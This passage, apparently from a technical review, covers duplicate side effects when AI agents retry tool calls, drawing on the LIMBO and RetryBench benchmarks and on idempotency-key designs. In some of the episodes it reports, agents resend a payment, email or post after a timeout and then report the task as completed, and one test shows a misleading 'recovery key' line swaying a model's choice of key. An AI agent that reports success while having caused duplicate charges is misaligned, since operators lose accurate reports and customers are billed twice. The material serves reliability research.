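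Otherwise the caller needs a limit on how long a request can stay in flight. If the service guarantees that no request takes effect more than Δ seconds after the timeout, the caller can wait until *t*₀ + Δ + λ, check once, and rely on the answer. Zhu and colleagues distinguish an accurate read from a final one. A list of charges can be correct to the second while an older request is still in flight and could add another charge. They also point out that a limit on the original request doesn't necessarily cover later attempts. If the agent waits two minutes and retries, and the retry also times out, it has a new request in flight and needs a limit for that one too. According to Li, few services document such a limit.

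### LIMBO

Li measured how agents behave in these situations with LIMBO, a test environment of six simulated services: billing, social media, support tickets, email, a database, and software deployment. Its tasks follow twelve templates. In one, the agent has to bill two or three customers and notify the finance department. In another, it has to announce a new release on two platforms, open a ticket, and email a summary. The longest involves about ten writes across five services.

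In each test run, or episode, the environment can attach one of twelve fault modes to one chosen write. Four end in a timeout: the write never happens, it happens but the reply is lost, it happens 90 seconds after the request, or it happens after a random delay. In two others, the service returns error 500, with or without having made the write. One mode interrupts a batch halfway, and one delivers a request twice. The remaining four are unambiguous failures, such as an outage or a limit on the number of requests.

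The clock is simulated, so an agent can wait for minutes without delaying the experiment. It can also ask a simulated operator, who checks what happened and replies after 15 simulated minutes. At the end, a program grades the episode from an effect ledger, a record of every effect. A double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

The experiments cover nine models from five providers and 25,930 episodes. Of these, 7,484 are for the main comparison of models, and the rest vary the harness, tools, instructions and wrappers. Li classes six of the models as frontier models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. The table gives the share of episodes in which these six and two weaker models, MAI-Code 1.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, duplicated an effect.

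| Fault | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout after a completed write (lost acknowledgement) | 0.5% | 18% |
| Error 500 after a completed write | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit, 90 seconds after the request | 56% | 70% and 71% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 75% and 75% |

When the write had not happened, the agents completed 99% of the tasks and created duplicates in 0.6% of episodes, so the low figures in the first two rows do not come from refusing to retry.

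### When the model matters, and when the tool does

After a lost acknowledgement, the service still holds evidence of whether the action happened, and the outcome depends on whether the model checks. Frontier models nearly always do. The two weaker models more often treat an error as proof that nothing happened. In one of Li's examples, GPT-5.4 mini gets error 500 after sending an email, sends the same email again, and reports the task as completed. GPT-4.1, an older model, duplicated effects in 83% of the episodes in which checking the service could have shown whether the action had happened, although it completed only 87% of its planned runs. Four of the frontier models duplicated effects in 1% or fewer of these episodes.

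When a write commits late, an agent that checks too soon finds no sign of it. Li describes an episode in which Claude Opus 5.5 posted a release announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement, and posted it again. It then opened the ticket, sent the email and reported the task as completed. At 90 seconds, the first post appeared as well. GPT-6 Astra hit the same fault in the same task but escalated instead of posting again, and the announcement went out once. Across the benchmark, agents that never repeated the write produced duplicates in 1% of 84 late-commit episodes.

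GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate under late commits, 25%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest among the frontier models, 72%. Models differ here too, but in how readily they hold back. Li also ran a wrapper that checked the true current state of every service with no lag. It still allowed duplicates in 46% of episodes with the 90-second delay, because that state doesn't include a request that hasn't arrived.

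With redelivery, the model has nothing to react to, because the call succeeds and the second copy of the request takes effect without any further action by the agent. Eight of the nine models end up at 74% or 75%, as one would expect if the rate depends almost entirely on the tools. The exception is GPT-4.1, at 85%, but its set of runs is incomplete. The important factor is the tool contract, which specifies whether a tool accepts idempotency keys, how soon its effects become visible, and whether they can be undone. Judging by Li's list of tasks, roughly a quarter of the writes that a fault could hit either accepted a key or were idempotent anyway. That would leave about three quarters exposed, close to the measured 74%.

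Li measured this with a statistical model that predicts whether an episode contains a duplicate, dividing the explained variation among the possible causes. For faults that a read-back can settle, the choice of language model accounts for 53% and the tool contract for 30%. For late commits and redelivery, the contract accounts for 81% and the language model for 8%. Li added this split after the planned analysis, which had pooled all the faults and attributed only 9% to the language model. The contrast between the two groups is more informative than the individual percentages, which depend on which language models are included. When Li compared only frontier models, which all handle a lost acknowledgement well, the language model's share for the first group of faults fell to 39%.

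Production harnesses barely changed the duplicate rate. GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent and OpenAI's Codex CLI were within a few points of a minimal harness running the same models. Agents also didn't seem to be more careful when a write was irreversible. After an unclear fault, they repeated irreversible writes such as emails without checking in 9.6% of episodes, and reversible ones in 6.3%. That gap is too small to show that they are less careful with irreversible writes.

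### A read-back that makes things worse

One platform in LIMBO offers no way to list posts, so an agent can't check whether its post went out. One might expect the most duplicates there. Frontier models duplicated writes without a read-back in 13% of episodes in which the write had taken effect or was about to. For writes with a read-back that was always up to date, the rate was 28%, and for those with a delayed one, 31%. (All these writes were non-idempotent and accepted no key.)

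When the agents had no way to check whether the write had happened, they asked the operator in 87% of these episodes. When they could read back the result, they nearly always did, and took an empty result to mean that the write had not happened. Delayed read-backs misled them even in the case that agents otherwise handle best. After a lost acknowledgement, agents that checked before repeating the write still created duplicates in 13.4% of episodes if the read lagged, compared with 0.8% if it was current.

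The comparison rests on a single simulated platform, and it makes a missing read-back look somewhat better than it should because Li's operator always knows the truth. A human operator might take hours to reply, or look at the same incomplete list and give the wrong answer. However, when Li tested an operator who never replies, the overall duplicate rate hardly changed (26%, compared with 28% when the operator replied). Even with these limits, tool builders should make status checks show whether an earlier request may still be pending, because an agent will otherwise take "not found" to mean that the action didn't happen.

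A safety measure can cause the same false confidence. One of Li's wrappers runs a check before allowing a repeated write, and the model is told that it will. With this wrapper, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of late-commit episodes instead of 12%, and checked and retried in 88% instead of 59%. The wrapper couldn't detect pending requests any better than the model could, so duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The wrapper did help MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, the weakest of the four models Li tried it on.

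### Without the words "exactly once"

Every task in LIMBO ends with an instruction to carry out each action exactly once. People seldom include this when they ask an agent to send an email or issue a refund. Li reran the same episodes on six models without the instruction.

| Fault | Duplicates with the sentence | Duplicates without it |
|---|---|---|
| A read-back can settle it | 12% | 22% |
| Late commit | 58% | 71% |
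| Redelivery | 74% | 75% |

Most of the change in the first row came from the weaker models, which went from 29% to 51%, while the frontier models went from 4% to 7%. The 0.5% figure for lost acknowledgements therefore describes capable models that have just received a reminder, and results are probably somewhat worse in ordinary use. The tools' descriptions also matter. In a separate comparison, deleting every statement about how quickly writes become visible raised the duplicate rate from 22% to 34%, while adding a warning that a write wasn't idempotent made almost no difference (24%).

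None of this care helps if the harness retries before the model sees an error, as many software libraries do by default. By the time the model gets a result, the service may have charged a card twice and returned a success message for the second charge. Li added a wrapper that repeated timed-out and failed requests up to three times. The share of episodes in which every effect occurred exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The four models had ranged from 59% to 79% without the wrapper, but all scored between 48% and 51% with it.

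### How long to wait

Many agents in LIMBO waited before retrying, but they counted from the timeout instead of from when the service processed the request. Suppose new emails take 120 seconds to show up in the Sent folder. An agent sends an email at 0 seconds, gets a timeout at 30, waits the documented 120 seconds, and finds nothing at 150. If the mail service processes the original request at 90 seconds, the message only shows up at 210. In late-commit episodes, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating the write created a duplicate. Almost all of them were using tools whose reads lag.

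Li therefore tested wrappers that handle the waiting. Each wrapper assumes a maximum time that a request can stay in flight. If it is unclear whether a write took effect, the wrapper holds any repeat until that time plus the documented read lag has passed since the original request. It then checks for the effect and sends the repeat only if the effect is missing. Li ran four models under two conditions, one with a fixed delay of 90 seconds and one with delays ranging from 40 seconds to two hours.

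| Assumed limit | Exactly once, 90-second delay | Minutes per episode | Exactly once, varying delay | Minutes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| 60 seconds | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| 120 seconds | 99% | 3.8 | not tested | |
| 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| 15 minutes | not tested | | 71% | 14.3 |
| 1 hour | not tested | | 84% | 49.9 |

With a fixed delay, waiting works once the assumed limit exceeds the true one, and it adds less than a minute per episode. An engineer who can get a short, reliable limit from a service should use it.

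The varying delays have a heavy tail, meaning that very long ones are fairly common. Li drew them so that a delay between one and two minutes is as likely as one between one and two hours. The chance that a delay is at most Δ seconds is ln(Δ/40) / ln(180), so doubling the wait covers only another 13 percentage points, whether from one minute to two or from 30 minutes to an hour. By this formula a one-hour limit covers 87% of delays, and it covered 82% of those that Li actually drew. In the remaining episodes, every repeat led to a duplicate.

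This kind of waiting is slow even when the caller knows exactly how long to wait. Li included a wrapper that knew in advance when each request would take effect and waited only that long. It reached 99%, but took 19.5 minutes per episode on average. Li's delays never exceed two hours, so a two-hour wait would have covered all of them. The caller of a real service doesn't know the maximum delay unless the provider states it.

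### From simulated faults to real services

A simulation allows comparisons that a live payment service can't. Li knows what happened to each request without relying on the agent's report, and can give every model the same fault at the same point in the same task. Li ran 868 episodes twice, and in 96% of them the two runs agreed on whether there was a duplicate. LIMBO is therefore good evidence about how agents respond after a fault, and about the effect of changing only the tool or only the instruction.

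LIMBO doesn't measure how often the faults occur in practice. The 56% for late commits is the chance that a late commit leads to a duplicate, so the number of customers who pay twice also depends on how common late commits are. Suppose, for illustration, that a service loses the acknowledgement of one write in 1,000 and commits one in 10,000 late. At LIMBO's rates for frontier models, a million writes would produce about five duplicates from lost acknowledgements and 56 from late commits, so the rarer fault would cause most of the duplicates. If late commits were a thousand times rarer than lost acknowledgements, lost acknowledgements would cause more. An operator would have to find the real frequencies by comparing the service's records with the requests that the harness sent.

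Some of the rates also depend on how Li built the environment. Redelivery would cause fewer duplicates if more of the simulated tools accepted keys, and how often an hour's wait succeeds depends on the distribution of delays Li chose. The results for individual models are also imprecise because there are only twelve task templates. GPT-6 Astra's 25% under late commits, for example, has a 95% interval of 13% to 42%. Proposition 1 doesn't depend on these choices, since it holds for every service without keys or a known limit.

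### When a retry is justified

In LIMBO, an agent can retry recklessly and be lucky. If the first request happened to disappear, a blind retry gives a perfect result. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, therefore score the decision separately from its outcome. In their rule, a retry is justified in either of two cases:

- The service guarantees that repeating this operation with this idempotency key won't create another effect.
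- In every hidden world that fits the evidence, the original attempt has ended without any effect and can't take effect later.

In symbols, let *o* be what the agent has observed, *c* what the service promises, and *W*(*o*, *c*) the set of worlds that fit both. A retry *a* is admissible if

ProtectedReplay(*a*, *c*) ∨ ∀*w* ∈ *W*(*o*, *c*): Terminal(*w*) ∧ EffectFree(*w*)

*HTTP Semantics* allows a request that isn't idempotent to be retried if the original never took effect. The rule in RetryBench also requires the original attempt to be over. In the example of the $40 charge, the request had not taken effect at 35 seconds in either column, but the attempt was over in only one of them.

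Suppose an agent asks a code-hosting service to create an issue (an entry in a project's list of problems) titled "Fix race", and the call times out. The agent searches for the issue and gets `not_found`, but the search may be out of date. Three situations fit this evidence. The table shows how many issues exist in the end after each choice the agent could make.

| The agent's choice | The original failed for good | The original is still pending | The issue exists, but the search hasn't caught up |
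|---|---|---|---|
| Send the request again with its original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Send it again with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Leave the outcome open | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Repeating the request with its original key produces one issue in every column, so the rule allows it. Without the key, the rule forbids a retry because only in the first column has the attempt ended without an effect, even though a retry would have worked there. A better search could make it safe to retry without a key. If the service returned a definite "not executed", and only after an attempt had permanently failed, the agent could rule out every column but the first.

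The rule is strict, because a single unlikely world is enough to forbid a retry. An agent could instead compare expected harms. If *p* is the chance that the original has taken effect or still will, *D* the harm of a duplicate, and *M* the harm of leaving the action undone, then retrying has the lower expected harm when *pD* < (1 − *p*)*M*, or equivalently when *p* < *M* / (*M* + *D*). For a code review comment, where a second copy is merely annoying, this would permit many retries that RetryBench marks as unjustified. But the agent rarely has any basis for estimating *p*, since a timeout looks the same whatever the cause. Zhu and colleagues use probabilities to choose among safe actions, but don't accept an unsafe action because harm is unlikely. That seems the better default for payments and emails.

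When the evidence is weak, models often retry anyway. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 four tasks of this kind with no key available, and the models chose to retry in 648 of 768 decisions. The models weren't told that search results could be out of date or that the original attempt might still be pending, so Liu and colleagues don't count these choices as violations. But agents in ordinary use may not be told this either.

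A test of one decision is also weak evidence of what an agent does over a whole task. In a related test, GPT-5.6 Sol left the outcome open in all 128 decisions, yet it created duplicates in 65% of LIMBO's late-commit episodes. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks and settings differ. But an agent in LIMBO can make up to 40 tool calls, so it can hold back once and still resend the request a few calls later.

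## Making a repeated request harmless

The agent in the "Fix race" example could safely repeat the request with its original idempotency key, whatever had happened to the first attempt. Such keys were in use long before AI agents, and payment companies in particular rely on them.

### How a key works

Take the $40 charge for order 1207 again, this time with a key.

1. Before the first attempt, the shop's software creates a key. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* suggests a random string, long enough that two operations never share one by accident.
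2. The software saves the key and sends it with the request, in a header named `Idempotency-Key`.
3. Stripe has no record of the key, so it carries out the charge and saves the status code and text of its response under the key.
4. The response gets lost. The software sends the same request with the same key.
5. Stripe finds the key, leaves the card alone and returns the saved response, with a header marking it as a replay.

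Other companies do much the same, but PayPal calls its header `PayPal-Request-Id`, and Square expects the key in the body of the request. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026) propose common rules in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, which is still a draft, for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The table compares the draft with version 1 of Stripe's API.

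| What arrives | Stripe, version 1 | IETF draft |
|---|---|---|
| A new key | Stripe executes the request and saves the response | The service processes the request normally |
| A known key, after the original finished | Stripe returns the saved response, even if it is an error 500 | The response should be consistent with the user's intent having been carried out |
| A known key, while the original is still running | Error 409 | Error 409 |
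| A known key with changed parameters | An error | Error 422 |
| An expired key | Stripe executes the request as a new one | The service sets the expiry policy and publishes it |

According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, a caller that gets error 409 should wait and retry with the same key, because a new key could start a second operation. To change a parameter, such as charging $35 instead of $40, the shop must first confirm that the original charge did not succeed and is not still running, then send the new amount under a new key.

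Keys also expire. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours and may delete them after that, so a caller should stop retrying 24 hours after the original request and look up the result instead. Version 2 of Stripe's API allows 30 days. Chargebee, which handles subscription billing, treats a repeated request as a replay for only 30 minutes. An agent that resumes a task after an hour would still be within Stripe's limit but would have missed Chargebee's.

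In version 1, Stripe also saves error 500 responses, so every repeat with the same key gets the same error, whether or not the charge went through. The key prevents a second charge, but the caller still doesn't know whether the first one succeeded. Stripe advises the caller to retrieve the charge, look at the request in Stripe's Dashboard, and use Stripe's event notifications. An agent that sees the same error three times might conclude that the key is faulty and create a new one, which could charge the customer again.

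The IETF draft has changed on this point. Under the previous draft of the same name (Jena and Dalal, 2025), the service returned the result of the completed operation, whether success or error, much as Stripe's version 1 does. The new wording allows a service to finish the interrupted work when the repeated request arrives, as Stripe's version 2 does where it can. The working group is still discussing the change.

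### Why keys are enough

Li proves that under certain conditions keys solve the whole problem of the missing reply. Proposition 2 assumes a service that

- executes each key at most once,
- returns the original outcome to every repeat, and
- resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped when the batch's key arrives again.

If the caller repeats its request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement, each effect then happens exactly once in all five outcome states.

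The effect happens exactly once. It happens at most once because the original request, every retry and every copy that the network makes carry the same key. It happens at least once because the caller keeps retrying until it has an acknowledgement, which requires at least one execution. The same argument applies to each item in a batch, because a resumed batch skips the items already done.

AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* points out that it is easy to ensure an action happens at most once or at least once, but harder to ensure both. A caller that sends one request and never retries acts at most once, and one that keeps sending until it hears back acts at least once. If every retry carries the same idempotency key, the caller can safely retry until it gets a response, because the service will not perform the action a second time.

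In the slow version of the $40 charge, the second request charges the card at 40 seconds. The first request arrives at 90 seconds with the same key, so the service does not charge the card again. The customer pays $40, even though the agent had no more information than it did when its careful check led to an $80 bill.

The short proof depends on details that a real system can get wrong. The first request must carry the key, because a key added only on the retry can't be matched to the original. With redelivery, the caller sees no error that would prompt it to add one. The service must store the key for as long as any copy of the request might still arrive. If requests were delayed as in LIMBO's heavy-tailed condition, between 40 seconds and two hours, about 27% would take longer than 30 minutes. With a window as short as Chargebee's, roughly that share would arrive after their key had expired.

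The caller must also get an acknowledgement eventually. Stripe's saved error 500 breaks this condition, because repeating the request returns the same error and the caller never learns whether the original request took effect. The key protects only what the service does under it. If `refund_payment` passes a key to the payment service and then sends the customer a confirmation email without one, calling it twice produces one refund and two emails.

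### A key made from the arguments

Ordinary software that retries keeps the request in memory and sends the same bytes again. A model reads the error message and writes a new tool call. Suppose that `refund_payment` also takes a reason, which appears on the customer's receipt, and that the refund for the broken kettle times out. The model's two calls might look like this:

```json
{"order": "1182", "amount": 40, "reason": "Kettle arrived broken"}
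{"order": "1182", "amount": 40, "reason": "Item damaged in transit"}
```

A programmer could compute the keys without the model by applying a hash function to the arguments. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and the same text always gives the same code. But the arguments in the two calls above differ, so they give different codes. The payment service then treats the second call as a new request, and the customer may get $80.

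Leaving the reason out of the hash fixes this case, but it can also block a refund that the customer is owed. Suppose a customer returns two $10 mugs from the same order a day apart, before the key expires. The second refund has the same order number and amount, so it gets the same key. The service returns the saved response from the first refund, the agent reports success, and the customer is $10 short. Amazon's cloud business faced the same ambiguity with virtual servers, according to a passage that a reader saved on Hypothesis, a web annotation service. A caller that requests the same kind of server twice may want two, so Amazon prefers to identify repeats by a label from the caller rather than by comparing the requests.

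The wrapper in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* adds the time, rounded to an interval, to the hash. This gives the refunds for the two mugs different keys only if they fall into different intervals. It also gives some retries a different key from the original request. The wrapper reuses the key for its own retry, but computes it again if the model calls the tool again. With five-minute intervals, a second call 30 seconds after the first falls into a different interval 10% of the time. A longer interval makes this rarer, but the wrapper then treats more genuine second refunds as retries.

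### A key written by the model

The tool can instead accept `idempotency_key` as an argument and let the model supply it. In Li's main experiment, frontier models attached a key to 98% of the writes that accepted one, without being told to, and weaker models to 85%. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 announced a software release on Mastodon and got a timeout, so it repeated the post under the key `lumen-7.11.2-announce-mastodon`. The first attempt had gone through, but the announcement appeared only once.

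Li also tested a variant of LIMBO in which every non-idempotent write accepts a key, and counted the outcomes when agents repeated a write that had not yet finished.

| What the agent did | Repeats | Share duplicated |
|---|---|---|
| Reused the original key | 432 | 0% |
| Had sent the first attempt without a key | 56 | 68% |
| Created a new key for the repeat | 2 | 100% |

The 0% is weak evidence about real services, because LIMBO's simulated services honour keys by design. It is more informative that the agents reused the right key in 432 of 490 repeats. One error was to append `-retry1` to the old key, which makes the service treat the repeat as a new request.

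Readable keys have other drawbacks. A model that calls its key `refund-1182` will probably choose the same name for the next refund on that order. Stripe warns against putting email addresses and other personal details into keys, and a model that builds keys from whatever data it has could easily include them. Jena and colleagues point out that an attacker who can guess a key may be able to fetch another customer's saved response, unless the service ties keys to the account that sent them.

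A model may also pick up the wrong key from its input, because logs and earlier tool results can contain keys that belong to other operations. Liu and colleagues tested this in the first study of RetryBench. They told the model that its request had timed out, that the original key was `key-A`, and that only the original key would prevent a duplicate. In most conditions they then added a line mentioning `key-B`. The table shows GPT-5.6 Luna's decisions, 40 for each wording.

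| Extra line in the input | Reused the right key | Retried with the wrong key | Left the outcome open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |

The two keys swapped places in half the runs. The rules were the same in every row and made the right answer plain, but calling the wrong key a "recovery key" stopped the model from using the right one in three out of four decisions. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with three new phrasings of each kind. The model reused the right key in 113 of 120 decisions when the extra line called the other key a neutral "key string", and in 27 of 120 when the line called the other key a possible, potential or proposed recovery key.

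The larger models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra reused the right key in all 40 decisions for each wording, so a stronger model may remove the problem. All three models ran with reasoning off, and Luna might do better with it on. Liu and colleagues chose the wordings themselves and don't know how often stray keys appear in practice. Still, a harness can avoid the risk with no downside by keeping keys out of the model's input.

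### A key fixed by the harness

In the third design, the harness creates a random key when the model first calls `refund_payment`, and stores it with a record of the action before sending anything. When the refund times out and the model makes its reworded call, the harness attaches the stored key. Li recommends this design, with one key for each intended action, and recommends that the harness replace any key the model supplies when it repeats a call.

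The harness should store the whole original request, not just the key. Stripe compares the parameters of a repeat with those of the original, and the reason has changed from "Kettle arrived broken" to "Item damaged in transit", so a request with the old key and the new text fails. The harness should use the model's second call only as a signal to resend the stored request.

The harness must also decide whether the second call is a retry. It can treat a call with the same tool and the same order as a retry while the outcome of the earlier call is unknown, and as a new action once that outcome is known. If the amount has changed, the harness should stop and resolve the earlier request first, as Stripe requires. This rule still fails when a second refund is really due before the outcome of the first is known, so the harness should tell the model that it has resent the earlier request.

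| Situation | Key from the arguments | Key from the model | Key from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model repeats the call word for word | One refund | One refund if it copies the key | One refund |
| The model rewords the reason | Two refunds, if the hash includes the reason | An error if it copies the key, two refunds if it invents a new one | One refund, if the harness resends the original |
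| The customer is due two refunds of $10 | One refund, if both calls give the same hash | Two refunds if it chooses a new key | Two refunds, once the first has settled |

In the first two rows, the first attempt took effect but its reply was lost. The harness does best because, as ordinary software, it can keep an exact copy of what it sent, though the copy lasts only as long as its storage. Stripe tells developers to save the key outside the running program if retries may continue after a restart, and suggests deriving it from something lasting, such as a shopping cart number. A shop could derive the refund's key from the support ticket number and the step within that ticket.

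### Keys on every write

In LIMBO's original version, only two of the eleven ways to make a non-idempotent write accept a key, and Li thinks many real services support keys even less. Li ran four models on the original tools and on the variant where every such write accepts a key, each with and without a wrapper called the guard. The guard attaches a key where the tool accepts one, checks whether a write already took effect before repeating it, waits out documented read lags, and blocks a repeat if no read can check the first attempt. The table gives the share of episodes with a duplicate.

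| Fault | Original tools | Original tools, guard | Keys on every write | Keys on every write, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Error 500 after a completed write | 21% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Interrupted batch | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 68% | 9% | 7% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 74% | 7% | 0% |

On the original tools, the guard removes every duplicate that a check can prevent, but it does not reduce duplicates caused by late commits or redelivery. Offering keys sharply reduces both kinds without changing the model or its instructions. With both keys and the guard, 99% of episodes ended with every effect in place exactly once. The remaining 7% under late commits probably come from agents that left out the key on the first request and supplied their own on the repeat, which did not match the one the guard had attached.

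Keys also save time. With varying delays, agents with keys on every write succeeded in 92% of episodes and took 0.9 simulated minutes on average, while the wrapper with the one-hour limit succeeded in 84% and took 50 minutes. But with the fixed delay, agents with keys succeeded in only 91% of episodes, a lower rate than with the two-minute wait, because agents sometimes forget a key.

Keys worked equally well in the minimal harness and the three production ones. With the original tools, GPT-5.6 Sol produced duplicates in 35% to 37% of the episodes with these faults, depending on the harness. With keys on every write, it produced none in any harness. These results come from one strong model, and weaker ones would omit more keys.

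### How retries multiply

Several layers of software can repeat the same request, and each may not detect the others' retries. The client library that the tool uses to reach the payment service retries after a connection error. If those retries fail, the harness may run the tool again. If that also fails, the model gets an error and may call the tool once more. A queue that holds tasks until a worker confirms finishing them may also give the whole task to another worker if no confirmation arrives.

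If layer *i* makes up to *aᵢ* attempts, the service may receive up to *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *aₙ* requests. With three attempts each for the library and the harness and two each for the model and the queue, one refund can produce up to 36 requests. The service receives all 36 only if nearly every attempt appears to fail, as happens when it executes the requests but loses the replies.

An idempotency key merges only the attempts that share it, so it doesn't cover retries started above the layer that created it. For example, Stripe's libraries can create keys automatically, but each key covers only the retries within one call to the library. If the harness calls the library again, the library creates a new key.

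| Where the key comes from | Different keys among the 36 requests |
|---|---|
| No keys, or a new one for every request | 36 |
| The client library, once per call to it | 12 |
| The harness, once per tool call by the model | 4 |
| The harness, once per intended action in a run | 2 |
| The task in the queue | 1 |

The right-hand column also gives the largest possible number of refunds. The highest layer that may retry should therefore supply the key. The other remedy is to have fewer layers retry. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* advises developers to choose which layer should retry, and to verify that a service is idempotent before adding retries.

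Switching off the remaining retries takes care, because libraries count attempts differently. In an AWS library, the setting `max_attempts` includes the first attempt, so AWS tells developers to set it to 1 for no retries. *Retries and Resilience*, from Pinecone, a company that sells a database for AI applications, says that setting `max_retries` to 0 stops retries for calls that manage the database. Calls that read or write its data over the web protocol still get four attempts. Programs that run a task as a series of saved steps add another layer of retries. One AWS toolkit for such programs reruns an interrupted step by default, but its documentation recommends a different setting for steps that charge a card or send a text message.

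Hidden retries are easy to miss because they look like an improvement. The wrapper that cut exactly-once success in LIMBO from 72% to 50% imitates the defaults of common client libraries. Agents using it still completed almost every task, and they made 6.6 tool calls per episode instead of 8.7, used about 30% fewer tokens, finished in less than half the simulated time and hardly ever needed the operator. A company that tracks only completed tasks and costs would conclude that the retries had helped, although half of the episodes contained a duplicate.

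### When the model provider runs the tool

Requests to the model also pass through a client library. Anthropic's Python library retries twice by default after connection errors, timeouts, conflicts, rate limits and server errors, according to its guide, *Python SDK*. OpenAI's library has the same defaults, according to documentation quoted in *API Dashboard Shows More Requests Than Sent via Python SDK*, a thread on the company's forum. A developer there had sent one request but found two in the logs, each with its own response, because the first had timed out on the developer's side and the library had sent another. Google's library retries up to four times, according to Google Cloud's *Retry strategy*.

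Repeating a request for text only uses more tokens. Repeating a request is also harmless when the harness runs the tools. If the model writes a call to `refund_payment` and the reply gets lost, the call never reaches the harness, so nobody gets a refund. The library sends the request again, and the harness executes the one call that arrives.

An automatic retry can repeat actions when the provider runs tools on its own servers while the request is open. The model may have used several tools before the connection breaks, and the library's second request starts the work from the beginning. With the default settings, one line of code can start three such runs. Anthropic's library waits ten minutes before it gives up on a request, so the program may not receive an error for half an hour. Repeated web searches waste money, but a tool that can write to an outside service may write again on each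 run. The model also generates new text each time, so its tool calls may differ between runs, and a key computed from their arguments would not reliably match.

None of these guides discusses this case, so the advice here is inferred from how the library and the provider's tools work. A developer who lets the provider run tools that write should set the library's retries to zero for those requests, and check what the first one did before sending another. Streaming the reply, which Anthropic recommends for long requests, makes an idle connection less likely to drop partway through.

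### Checking when there is no key

If a tool accepts no key, a wrapper can at least check whether a write went through before repeating it. *Verified Tool Calls* reports an experiment on this with 300 runs of one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two tasks (activating a customer account and recording an invoice). At the highest fault rate, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 72% to 20% on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second.

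The comparison favours the wrapper, however, because the baseline model was told to retry a failed call directly, without checking the outside state, and to leave out idempotency keys. The gains therefore show how much checking helps compared with an agent told not to check. LIMBO offers a fairer comparison, because Li added the same kind of wrapper to models without those instructions. The wrapper made almost no difference to strong models, because they already check. Exactly-once success changed from 79% to 78% for GPT-6 Sol and stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5. Only MAI-Code 1.1 Flash gained, from 59% to 62%.

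Another part of the first experiment also gives some reason to doubt the retry. A version that checked for the effect and reported failure if it was missing, without retrying, completed about 80% of tasks and produced duplicates in 20%. The full version, which retried when the effect was missing, completed 72% and produced duplicates in 28%. The difference may be noise, but each retry is also another request that can go wrong.

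Li's guard has the same limits, and telling GPT-6 Sol that the guard would check also made the model less cautious. Across all faults, GPT-6 Sol's exactly-once success rate fell from 79% to 76%, while MAI-Code 1.1 Flash's rose from 59% to 76%. Li recommends attaching keys silently, or telling the model that the outcome is unknown without promising to resolve it.

Li also measured the most that software on the caller's side could achieve. An artificial wrapper with access to every request in flight, which blocked each repeat that would have caused a duplicate, reached 87% on the original tools. In 95% of the episodes where it still failed, the network had delivered a request twice to a tool that accepts no key, a failure that only the tool's developer can prevent.

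### No standard key for tools

For agents, the Model Context Protocol would be the obvious place for a common rule on repeated requests. Its request numbers can't identify a repeat, because a client that retries after a broken connection must use a new number. A server can declare that a tool is idempotent, but only as a hint. In September 2026, two months after the protocol's latest revision, Li was still calling for a standard key parameter, a way to look up the status of every write, and documented limits on how long a request can stay in flight.

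A developer can add a key to a tool without waiting for a standard, because the protocol passes the tool's arguments through to the server. LIMBO's tools work this way, and the models used the keys from the descriptions alone. But as long as each developer chooses the argument's name, how long the key lasts and how the tool responds to a repeat, a harness can't attach keys to an unfamiliar tool automatically. Somebody has to configure the harness for each tool or let the model supply the key.

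## Why the same request can lead to different actions

When the kettle refund timed out, the model gave a different reason in its second call, which was enough to change a key made from the arguments. If the shop runs the whole task twice from the same opening message, the actions can change too. One run may look up the order and refund $40, while another first emails the customer to ask for a photo. How much two runs can differ depends partly on what the agent can do at each step.

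### Closed and open action spaces

An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take next. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) lists three kinds: sending a message to the user, calling a tool with specific arguments, and ending the task.

Suppose `refund_payment` takes an order number and one of three reason codes, and always refunds the full price. For order 1182, the model can make only three valid calls, and a tester can try them all. If the developer replaces the codes with 200 characters of free text, lower-case letters and spaces alone allow more than 10²⁸⁶ different calls. Nearly all of them have the same effect on the customer's card, so a huge action space isn't dangerous in itself.

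A tool becomes dangerous when the text a model sends it determines what it does. A shell, the program in which people type commands to a computer, may appear in the tool list as one tool with one argument, `command`. Depending on the command, that tool can copy a file, empty a database or contact a payment service. A browser is similar because every page has its own buttons and forms. Nobody can list in advance all the actions either tool could take.

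The tools available to an agent can also change while it runs. The operator of an MCP server can add a tool or change what an existing one does. Tests run before the change then cover a different set of actions from the one the agent has afterward.

Agents are harder to test because the same request can lead to different actions. Engineers often measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this measure doesn't work for agents, because inputs, tool calls and states of the environment combine in too many ways. They suggest counting the types of behaviour or known types of failure that the tests cover, though this still leaves out any type nobody has thought of.

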